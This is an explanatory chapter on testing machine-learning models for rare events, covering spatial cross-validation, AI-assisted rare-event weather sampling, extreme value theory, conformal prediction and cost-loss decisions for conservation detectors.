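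Researchers compared ways to estimate a model's error using a map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth so that they could calculate each model's real error. They drew 500 training points, fitted a model, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times. When the points were spread over the whole area, holding out random points gave an estimate that was nearly right, while holding out whole geographic blocks of points overestimated the error. When the points were clustered, random hold-outs underestimated the error and block hold-outs still overestimated it. Only testing on a new sample of randomly chosen places gave the right error in both cases.

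*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) traces much of the dispute to the two sides estimating different things. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error of one finished map, while advocates of blocks want to know how well a model will predict in places unlike those it trained on. Roberts and colleagues themselves warned that holding out a block can remove a whole type of climate from the training data, which forces the model to extrapolate and makes its ordinary predictions look worse than they are.

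Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose a compromise that splits the data so that held-out points are about as far from the remaining training points as places on the map are from their nearest training point. In a repeat of the Amazon experiment, this gave reliable estimates whether the training points were evenly spread, uneven or clustered. But when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, every kind of hold-out, including blocks, underestimated the error. The new region had conditions that appeared nowhere in the data, so no split could reproduce them. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise against predicting for such places.

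Block hold-outs may be too harsh or too lenient for rare cases, depending on how the model will be used. A botanist filling gaps between surveyed valleys needs a milder test than an agency taking a detector to another country. The harsher test doesn't always change the result much, as when blocks lowered accuracy only from 78.8% to 75.4% in *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026), which mapped wheat in Punjab. Blocks can also group similar environments instead of neighbouring places. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) found in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* that this worked about as well as regional blocks of a suitable size.

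Blocks are harder to use for rare species, because the sightings may all fall into a few of them. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) notes that there is no obvious way to give each block a fair share of a rare outcome. If a plant grows in only three valleys, at least seven out of ten blocks will contain none of it, and recall in those blocks is undefined. Holding out each valley in turn makes more sense. This gives three independent results, however many plants each valley has.

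### Copying simulations that are heading for an extreme

Block hold-outs rearrange existing data, so they cannot supply a heatwave more extreme than any on record. A climate model can simulate one, but a thousand simulated summers contain on average only one once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave. Rare-event sampling produces such extremes with less computation. It runs many simulations at once, pauses them at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading for an extreme and drops some of the others. Each simulation has a weight that keeps the final probabilities correct.

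Suppose 100 simulations each start with a weight of 1%, and after two weeks 10 of them look likely to end in extreme heat. The researchers replace each of these 10 with five slightly altered copies, each with a weight of 0.2%. They keep 50 of the other 90 and raise the weight of each to 1.8%, so there are still 100 simulations and the weights add up to 100%. If five of the copies end in extreme heat and no other simulation does, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.2% = 1%. At that probability, 100 simulations without copying would produce one example on average.

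The method depends on recognising early which simulations are promising. Earlier versions copied those that were already hot, which works for a hot season but not for a hot week, because today's temperature is a poor guide to the weather a few weeks ahead. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI weather model to choose which simulations to copy. They trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simple and fast climate model, and then ran 400 PlaSim simulations from 2 July to early August. At each selection, the AI model made 100 forecasts for every simulation, and the simulation's score was the average forecast temperature for the target week and region. At the first selection, a simulation that scored one standard deviation above the average would receive, on average, about five times as many copies as one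 with an average score.

PlaSim takes so little computing power that the researchers could also run 50,000 ordinary simulations as a check. The table shows how well each method estimated the rarity of a week of extreme heat in France and the US Midwest.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary simulations | Accurate only up to about the once-in-50-years heatwave |
| Copying simulations that are already hot | Levelled off beyond about 100 years, wrongly suggesting a maximum temperature |
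| Copying simulations chosen by AI forecasts | Accurate up to about 50,000 years |
| 50,000 simulations by the AI model alone | Wrong even for heatwaves expected once in decades |

The AI-assisted method produced as many examples of once-in-10,000-year heatwaves as ordinary simulation, using less than a hundredth of the computation. In the Midwest, it reduced the computation needed to estimate their probability by a similar factor. In France, that reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest heatwaves.

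These savings leave out the computing time for the AI forecasts. Leaving it out is reasonable for a full-scale climate model, which can be tens of thousands of times slower than an AI model. In this experiment, though, the AI model was only about ten times faster than PlaSim and made 100 forecasts per simulation at each selection, so the forecasts probably took more computing time than the simulations. The probabilities also apply only to summers that begin like the one Lancelin and colleagues chose. For France, they started from the conditions that had led to the hottest such week in 100 simulated years.

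The speedup is smaller for short events, because copies of a simulation need time to diverge and a downpour may end before they do. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, estimated extremes of temperature and daily rainfall about 5 to 10 times faster than with ordinary simulation.

The last row of the table also shows how to test an AI model. The model forecast the coming weeks well enough to pick out promising simulations, but the heatwaves it generated on its own occurred with the wrong frequency. Rare-event sampling could make such a check practical for climate models that are too slow to run 50,000 times. But like any test on simulated weather, this check measures performance only in the simulated climate.

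### Turning ordinary storms into extreme ones

When testers want a few very severe cases and don't need their probability, they can search for them directly. The altered version of Hurricane Fiona described earlier came from such a search. Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network and can calculate how a small change in the starting weather would affect the forecast. They minimised a loss of the form

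(forecast − target)² + penalty for changing the starting weather + penalty for noise in the first hour.

The target was a very deep low where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012. Sandy's own lowest pressure was 940 hPa. Researchers ran the forecast, calculated which small changes would bring it closer to the target, made those changes, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The same settings worked for five storms that had stayed out at sea.

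| Storm | Lowest pressure, unaltered forecast | Lowest pressure, altered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
| Maria (2017) | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

A tester could check whether another forecasting model also predicts a severe storm on the coast from the altered starting weather. If it doesn't, either model could be wrong. The search looks for any change that deepens the storm, so it may exploit an error in NeuralGCM. Hakim and Agrawal reran the altered Fiona in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, each with a separately trained neural network, and pressure still fell to 927 and 929 hPa. This makes an error specific to the coarse version less likely, but they have not yet tried a conventional high-resolution model.

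The altered storms can reveal a model's weaknesses, but they should not count towards a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely they are. When Hakim and Agrawal changed Fiona's starting weather at random 1,000 times, with changes of similar size, no storm came close to the optimised one. If the random changes were realistic, the rule of three would put the probability of such a storm below about 0.3%. The optimised storm also needed a pool of air about as cold as weather balloons have ever measured in that area at that time of year.

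### Extending the tail beyond the worst cases

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events beyond the record from the shape of the most extreme observations. The usual method picks a high threshold and looks only at how far observations exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, the probability that an excess is larger than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A negative ξ means that there is a highest possible value, and a positive one means that very large values are much more likely.

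Suppose a river has risen above 4 m ten times in 100 years, and that σ is 0.5 m. The estimated size of rarer floods depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape | Level expected once in 100 years | Level expected once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 4.9 m | 5.5 m |
| ξ = 0 | 5.2 m | 6.3 m |
| ξ = 0.2 | 5.5 m | 7.8 m |

Ten floods are too few to tell these shapes apart. Lancelin and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted tails to sets of 400 ordinary PlaSim simulations. The uncertainty ranges contained the correct values, but for heatwaves expected about once in 10,000 years, the ranges were up to four times as wide as with AI-assisted sampling.

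The same mathematics can forecast a model's failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how likely a language model is to misbehave at least occasionally when it receives far more queries than its developers tested. A test that records only whether the model misbehaved reveals nothing until the first failure. They instead measured the probability p that each query leads to the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. They converted it into a score,

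ψ = −log(−log p),

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extending the line estimates the score of the worst query in a much larger set. With a = −2, for example, if the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 0.005%, the worst of 1,000 would have a probability of about 4% and the worst of 10,000 about 37%. A test with 100 queries would almost certainly show no failures, even though the highest failure probabilities among them already suggest that a larger set would produce some.

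Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In their tests of harmful requests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was about a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

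Testers could test a detector of rare animals in a similar way, since it gives each known animal a score and they can see how narrowly that score passed the alarm threshold. But the forecast assumes that later cases come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. The method also cannot predict a new cause of failure. The Swiss river model that could not predict more than 73 mm a day might have made only small errors on the ordinary floods in a test, and even the largest of those errors might have shown no sign of the limit.

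### A test plan for a bullfrog detector

Suppose a conservation agency wants to put sound recorders at ponds to catch new bullfrog invasions early. Each alarm sends a crew to the pond. The agency requires the detector to find at least 80% of invaded ponds in one night of recording and to raise false alarms on fewer than 2% of nights at uninvaded ponds. (For how to choose such limits, see [when performance on rare cases is good enough to act on](#).)

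Each test case is one pond on one night, picked at random from the calling season. A bullfrog may call hundreds of times in a night, but those calls count as one case. All the ponds should be in regions that supplied no training recordings, since the agency will use the detector in new places. The agency should establish which ponds have bullfrogs by trapping, searching by torchlight or testing the water for DNA. If it chose ponds from the detector's alarms, it would leave out every pond that the detector misses.

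| | Ponds with bullfrogs | Ponds without bullfrogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ponds in the test | 37 | 400 |
| The detector passes with | At most 3 misses | At most 3 false alarms |
| A pass shows, with 95% confidence | Recall above 80% | False alarms on under 2% of nights |
| Chance that a good detector passes | 89%, if its true recall is 95% | 86%, if its true rate is 0.5% |

A detector with a true recall of 90% would meet the agency's requirement but pass the recall test only about half the time. The agency could reduce the risk of rejecting such a detector by testing on more invaded ponds. If the agency can find only 14, a detector must detect the species in all of them to pass, and a detector with a true recall of 95% would do so only 49% of the time.

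Invaded ponds make up a much larger share of the test set than of the region, so the agency has to reweight the results to estimate precision. Suppose the detector finds 34 of the 37 invaded ponds and raises two false alarms at the 400 uninvaded ones. If one pond in 200 across the region is invaded, about half of the detector's alarms there would be real. Given the uncertainty in the detection and false-alarm rates, the share could be nearer 20%, which the agency should know before it hires a crew. If the detector also gives probabilities, the agency can check their reliability using a proper scoring rule with the same weights.

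Another set of recordings should cover edge cases, such as rain, traffic, faint calls and loud choruses of native frogs. Twenty nights with bullfrogs in each condition are enough to show that the detector misses half of the rainy nights, but too few to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 95%. The agency should report these results separately, because it chose the nights for their difficulty.

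The agency should fix the number of ponds before the test begins. Checking the results along the way and stopping when they look good enough makes it more likely that a poor detector will pass. For example, the agency might stop after 14 ponds with no misses, 22 with one, 30 with two or 37 with three. Each of these results would be convincing if the agency had planned for that number of ponds alone. But with all four checks, a detector with a true recall of only 80% would pass about 10% of the time, twice the intended risk. Stopping early to reject the detector is safe, so the test can end at the fourth miss or the fourth false alarm. If the developers then use the recordings to improve the detector, those ponds become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

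## When performance on rare cases is good enough to act on

The conservation agency can measure how often its bullfrog detector misses an invaded pond and how often it sends a crew to a pond without bullfrogs. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how serious each error is for the agency. Other users may face different consequences from the same errors, so a model that is very useful to one may be useless to another.

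### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting against an event costs C, whether or not the event happens, and avoids a loss of L if it does. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C ÷ L.

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses this rule to compare weather models. Someone who can protect €100,000 of stock from a flood for €1,000 should act at any flood probability above 1%. L includes only the loss that acting avoids, so if sandbags would save only half the stock, L is €50,000 and the threshold is 2%.

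In an invented example, two models forecast floods on 1,000 days, 20 of which have floods. Model A gives a flood probability of 80% on 15 days, 12 of which have floods, and about 0.8% on the other 985, 8 of which have floods. Model B gives 10% on 200 days, which include all 20 floods, and 0% on the other 800. Both models are calibrated. Protecting the stock costs €1,000 a day.

| | Model A | Model B |
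|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Total cost to a user with €100,000 at stake | €815,000 | €200,000 |
| Total cost to a user with €4,000 at stake | €47,000 | €80,000 |

The user with €100,000 at stake acts when the forecast probability of a flood is above 1%. This user would act on 15 days with model A and be unprotected in 8 floods, but would act on 200 days with model B and be protected in every flood. Model A has the better average score, yet it costs this user four times as much as model B. The user with €4,000 at stake acts only above 25%. Model B's forecasts never exceed that threshold, so model A is the better choice for this user.

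The Brier score favours model A because it gives equal weight to every cost-loss ratio between 0 and 1. If L is 1 and C varies evenly between 0 and 1, a user's average cost per day is

(Brier score + share of days with a flood) ÷ 2.

Users with a ratio below 2% make up only 2% of that average, although they have the most to lose relative to the cost of acting. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, explain that every proper score corresponds to some cost function, so choosing a score also means choosing a type of user.

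Raeth and Ludwig compared the AI ensemble ArchesWeatherGen with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on invented but plausible decisions in Europe in 2021. At 15 days ahead, the two had similar average scores for temperature. However, the AI model cut frost costs by up to 15% for farmers whose plants die only in severe cold and raised them by up to 11% for those with more sensitive plants. These figures are rough because each model was scored against its own reference data, and the two references may differ on which nights had frost.

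Forecasters often summarise such results as relative economic value, which is 0 for a forecast that saves a user nothing compared with the cheaper of always acting and never acting, and 1 for a perfect forecast. For the user with €100,000 at stake, model A has a value of 0.19 and model B has 0.82. The value is usually highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, because always acting and never acting then cost the same. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of repair crews for power cuts caused by weather, the peak is at a ratio of 0.022. Those forecasts help most when being unprepared for a power cut costs about 45 times as much as having a crew ready.

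A deterministic forecast is useful to fewer users than an ensemble because it cannot give a small probability. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the two for unusually warm weather one day ahead. The deterministic forecast had value for cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71.

### When to send a crew to a pond

Suppose a visit to a pond costs the agency €500. Removing bullfrogs costs €5,000 if a crew finds them early and €55,000 once they have spread, so finding them early saves €50,000. The cost-loss ratio is €500/€50,000, or 1%, so a visit is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. In the earlier test, about half of the detector's alarms were likely to be real, or 20% on a pessimistic estimate, so the agency should send a crew to every alarm.

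It should probably also make the detector more sensitive. The table assumes that 5 of 1,000 ponds have bullfrogs and that a crew always finds them. The detector's two looser settings are invented.

| | Crew visits | Invasions missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visits | 0 | 5 | €250,000 |
| Recall 80%, false alarms at 2% of uninvaded ponds | 24 | 1 | €62,000 |
| Recall 95%, false alarms at 8% | 84 | 0.25 | €55,000 |
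| Recall 99%, false alarms at 30% | 303 | 0.05 | €154,000 |
| A visit to every pond | 1,000 | 0 | €500,000 |

The detector in the second row, which only just meets the agency's original requirement, saves about three quarters of the cost of doing nothing. The 95% setting saves slightly more, even though about 19 in 20 of its alarms are false.

These results assume that finding an invasion early saves €50,000, but nobody knows the exact figure. If it saved only €5,000, the 80% setting would be the cheapest, and the 95% setting would cost more than never visiting a pond. The agency doesn't need an exact figure, though. The 95% setting needs about 60 more visits to find 0.75 more invasions, which is worthwhile if finding one early saves more than about €40,000.

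The same calculation helps with a protected species, whose loss is even harder to price. If a survey costs €2,000 and a species distribution model gives a 4% chance that a protected newt lives on a building site, the survey is worthwhile if finding the newt in time is worth more than €50,000.

Some field systems already use low thresholds for this reason. Alsini describes an automatic bait station for an invasive canid that offers bait when the model is only 5% confident. It offered 19 baits in the field, and the target animals took 7.

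### The area of applicability

The cost-loss rule gives bad advice when the probability is wrong, which is most likely in conditions unlike the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a way to mark such places on a map. They put all the predictors on the same scale, multiply each by its importance in the model, and measure how far each new place is from the most similar training point. They then calculate

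dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training point ÷ average distance between training points.

If the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and training points are on average 2.29 units apart, the index is 1.07.

To set a cutoff, they calculate the same index for every training point, measuring the distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. The cutoff is the value that 95% of training points do not exceed. Places with an index below the cutoff form the area of applicability, where the model's average error should match its cross-validation error.

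Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true values everywhere. On average, the errors inside the area matched the cross-validation errors. In one example, cross-validation gave a typical error of 0.08, and the real error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The disagreement between a random forest's trees, which modellers often use to measure uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the real errors here.

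The simulations favoured the method because climate alone determined the outcome. The models for the New Zealand lizards had no data on predators, so a valley could be well inside the area of applicability and still have no lizards. A single unusual training point can also make the index low. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, therefore adds a count of the training points that are similar enough to the new place.

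### Conformal prediction

A classifier can express doubt by naming several species instead of one. Conformal prediction turns its probabilities into lists that contain the right species with a guaranteed frequency, however poor the classifier is. The user takes n labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on, known as calibration examples. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct species. For a 95% guarantee, the user sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as the cutoff the one in position

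k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.

For a new picture, the list includes every species with a score at or below the cutoff. On average, at least 95% of lists will contain the right species if the new pictures come from the same source as the calibration examples. A long list means the classification is uncertain.

The guarantee covers all pictures together, so the lists can meet it and still miss a rare species every time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a rare orchid. If the lists contain the right species for 950 of the other 990 pictures but never for the orchid, their coverage is still 95%.

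Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found this problem in photographs of 1,081 plant species from the identification app Pl@ntNet. The lists averaged 1.57 species and were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, but for 421 species they did so half of the time or less. The count of 421 is approximate because more than two thirds of the species had fewer than ten test pictures.

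The obvious remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each species, using only pictures of that species. This requires enough pictures for position k to exist. With 19 pictures, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the cutoff is the highest score. With 18, k is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no 19th score. The guarantee then holds only if the species goes on every list. To be able to leave a species off some lists, a 95% guarantee for that species requires at least 19 calibration pictures of it, and a 90% guarantee requires at least 9.

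Most of the Pl@ntNet species had too few examples. With a separate cutoff for each species and a 90% target, no species had coverage below 50%, but the average list contained 780 species, too many to help someone identify a plant. Ding and colleagues got a better compromise by dividing each species' probability by its share of the training data and using one cutoff for all species. The average list grew only to 2.57 species, and the number of poorly covered species fell from 421 to 180.

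Even 19 examples give an unreliable cutoff. The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration examples, and about one in seven sets of 19 would give a true coverage below 90%. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that many plant species fell short of their coverage target when each had its own cutoff, partly for this reason. The guarantee also doesn't hold at a new site with different cameras, because the new pictures don't come from the same source as the calibration examples.

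### AI and physics-based forecasts side by side

Weather centres have mostly added AI models to their physics-based ones instead of replacing them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a 51-member AI ensemble alongside its physics-based system on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, and *Newsletter No 187* (ECMWF, 2026) describes the aim as combining their strengths.

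The US weather agency, NOAA, also merges the two kinds of forecast. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that NOAA's hybrid ensemble has 62 members, 31 of them from an AI ensemble that needs 9% of the computing power of the physics-based one. In initial tests, the hybrid consistently beat both the AI ensemble and the physics-based ensemble. Some of that gain may come from having more members.

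A combined ensemble is useful to people with large losses because it keeps a warning that only one kind of model gives. If 3 of 31 physics-based members show a flood and no AI member does, the combined probability is about 5%, which is enough to justify acting for anyone with a cost-loss ratio of 1%. Agreement between the two kinds of model is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the European Centre (ECMWF), its AI ensemble starts from the physics-based system's estimate of current conditions, so an error in that estimate affects both.

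Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center judge for themselves how much weight to give each model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google DeepMind's model had track errors up to 30% smaller than the centre's official five-day forecasts in the season to early September, but the European Centre's AI model greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. A correction introduced in August cut the European model's intensity error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms, but it applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble.

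When Hurricane Isaias approached Florida in October 2026, physics-based models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right stretch of coast from the start. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the centre's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better. Forecasters also smooth out sudden jumps between model runs. Lowry notes that they knowingly give up some accuracy to do this, because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours.

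Physics-based models also remain a safeguard when conditions are unfamiliar. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes a comparison of AI atmosphere models that worked well on short-term forecasts but gave very different and mostly unreliable answers when researchers raised ocean temperatures uniformly.

### How conservation programmes share the work

Conservation programmes use AI mainly to reduce the number of pictures and recordings that people have to check. In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026), for example, a model rated the body condition of deer in 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, a job that would have taken a person more than five months.

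The programmes in Alsini's review differ widely in how many animals the AI misses:

| Programme | Work saved | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rodent alarms from 10 cameras on an island | People review alarms within 24 hours, where memory cards used to wait 56.5 days; yearly upkeep fell from $7,842 to $896 | 6.6% of rodents |
| Filter for empty pictures in a search for snakes in the Everglades | Removes 94.5% of empty pictures | 83% of snake pictures, against 4% for people |
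| Filter for pictures of lake birds | None, because the researchers rejected it and checked every picture | 45% of birds, with 97.5% of detections false |

The island programme comes closest to making a cost-loss decision. It accepts many false alarms for another species so it can rely on the rodent alarm, and 99.8% of its rodent alarms are correct. The snake and bird projects used MegaDetector, the general animal detector, without training it on their own pictures. MegaDetector found most of the large snakes but few of the small ones.

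Many programmes use the model's confidence to choose which pictures people review. A project on small Arctic mammals accepts every label with a confidence above 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. Retraining on local pictures raised the share of labels above that threshold from 73.7% to 94.9%, which cut the reviewers' work by about four fifths.

In *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026) checked the pictures or recordings whose labels would most improve the estimate of where a species lives. This came close to the results of checking everything and took far fewer checks than untargeted review needed. They tested it only on the 50 most common birds in one dataset and the 25 most common species in another, because the rarest species are hard to model even with complete labels.

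### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending low-confidence cases to experts works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. If a detector misidentifies a rare animal with 99% confidence, no expert will review the picture. Experts also won't see animals that the detector misses, as happened with most of the Everglades snakes.

A rule that sends only low-confidence detections to people for checking may send very few, as the detector in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* shows. Across 48,165 labelled examples in 31 classes, its average confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 for every class, including the rarest, and only 13 detections scored below 0.4. The pictures came from its own dataset, so high confidence is unsurprising and most of the labels may well be right. The danger is that the model stays as confident at a new site, where its accuracy is probably lower.

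Paez Salamanca tested GPT-5.2 on photographs of Colombian vertebrates and recorded its confidence as well as its accuracy. The model named the right species in 948 of 10,000 photographs. It marked 154 answers as high confidence, 8,357 as medium and 1,489 as low. Since only 948 answers were correct overall, at least 88% of the medium-confidence answers must have been wrong. If experts had reviewed only the low-confidence answers, they would have missed more than 7,500 mistakes. If they had reviewed the medium-confidence answers too, they would have checked 98.5% of the photographs. A model's own confidence labels can therefore be almost useless for deciding what to check, at least when it isn't allowed to answer "unknown".

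Reviewers can also go wrong when they choose from a model's suggestions. In Ding and colleagues' analysis, even an expert who always recognises the right species when it is on the list would misidentify the 421 poorly covered plants at least half of the time, because the right name would be missing. If the app then trained on those answers, it could become even less likely to suggest the rare plants.

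Paez Salamanca recommends sending records to an expert when the stakes are high, for example whenever the species may be threatened, newly described or outside its known range. This catches common animals that a model labels as rare, but it can miss rare animals that a model labels as common. A rule that sends every picture labelled "red squirrel" to an expert would have missed the three pictures of red squirrels that Fergus's model labelled as grey.

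The cost-loss rule can also determine which confident answers to check. Suppose a trap for grey squirrels sends a picture before it closes, a check costs €0.50, and harming a red squirrel counts as a loss of €1,000. A person should check any picture with more than a 0.05% chance of showing a red squirrel. A confidence of 99% in "grey squirrel" leaves up to a 1% chance, so where red squirrels live nearby, someone should look at every picture. If the pictures are used only to estimate numbers, a mistake does much less harm, and checking a random sample of the confident labels and the supposedly empty pictures is enough.
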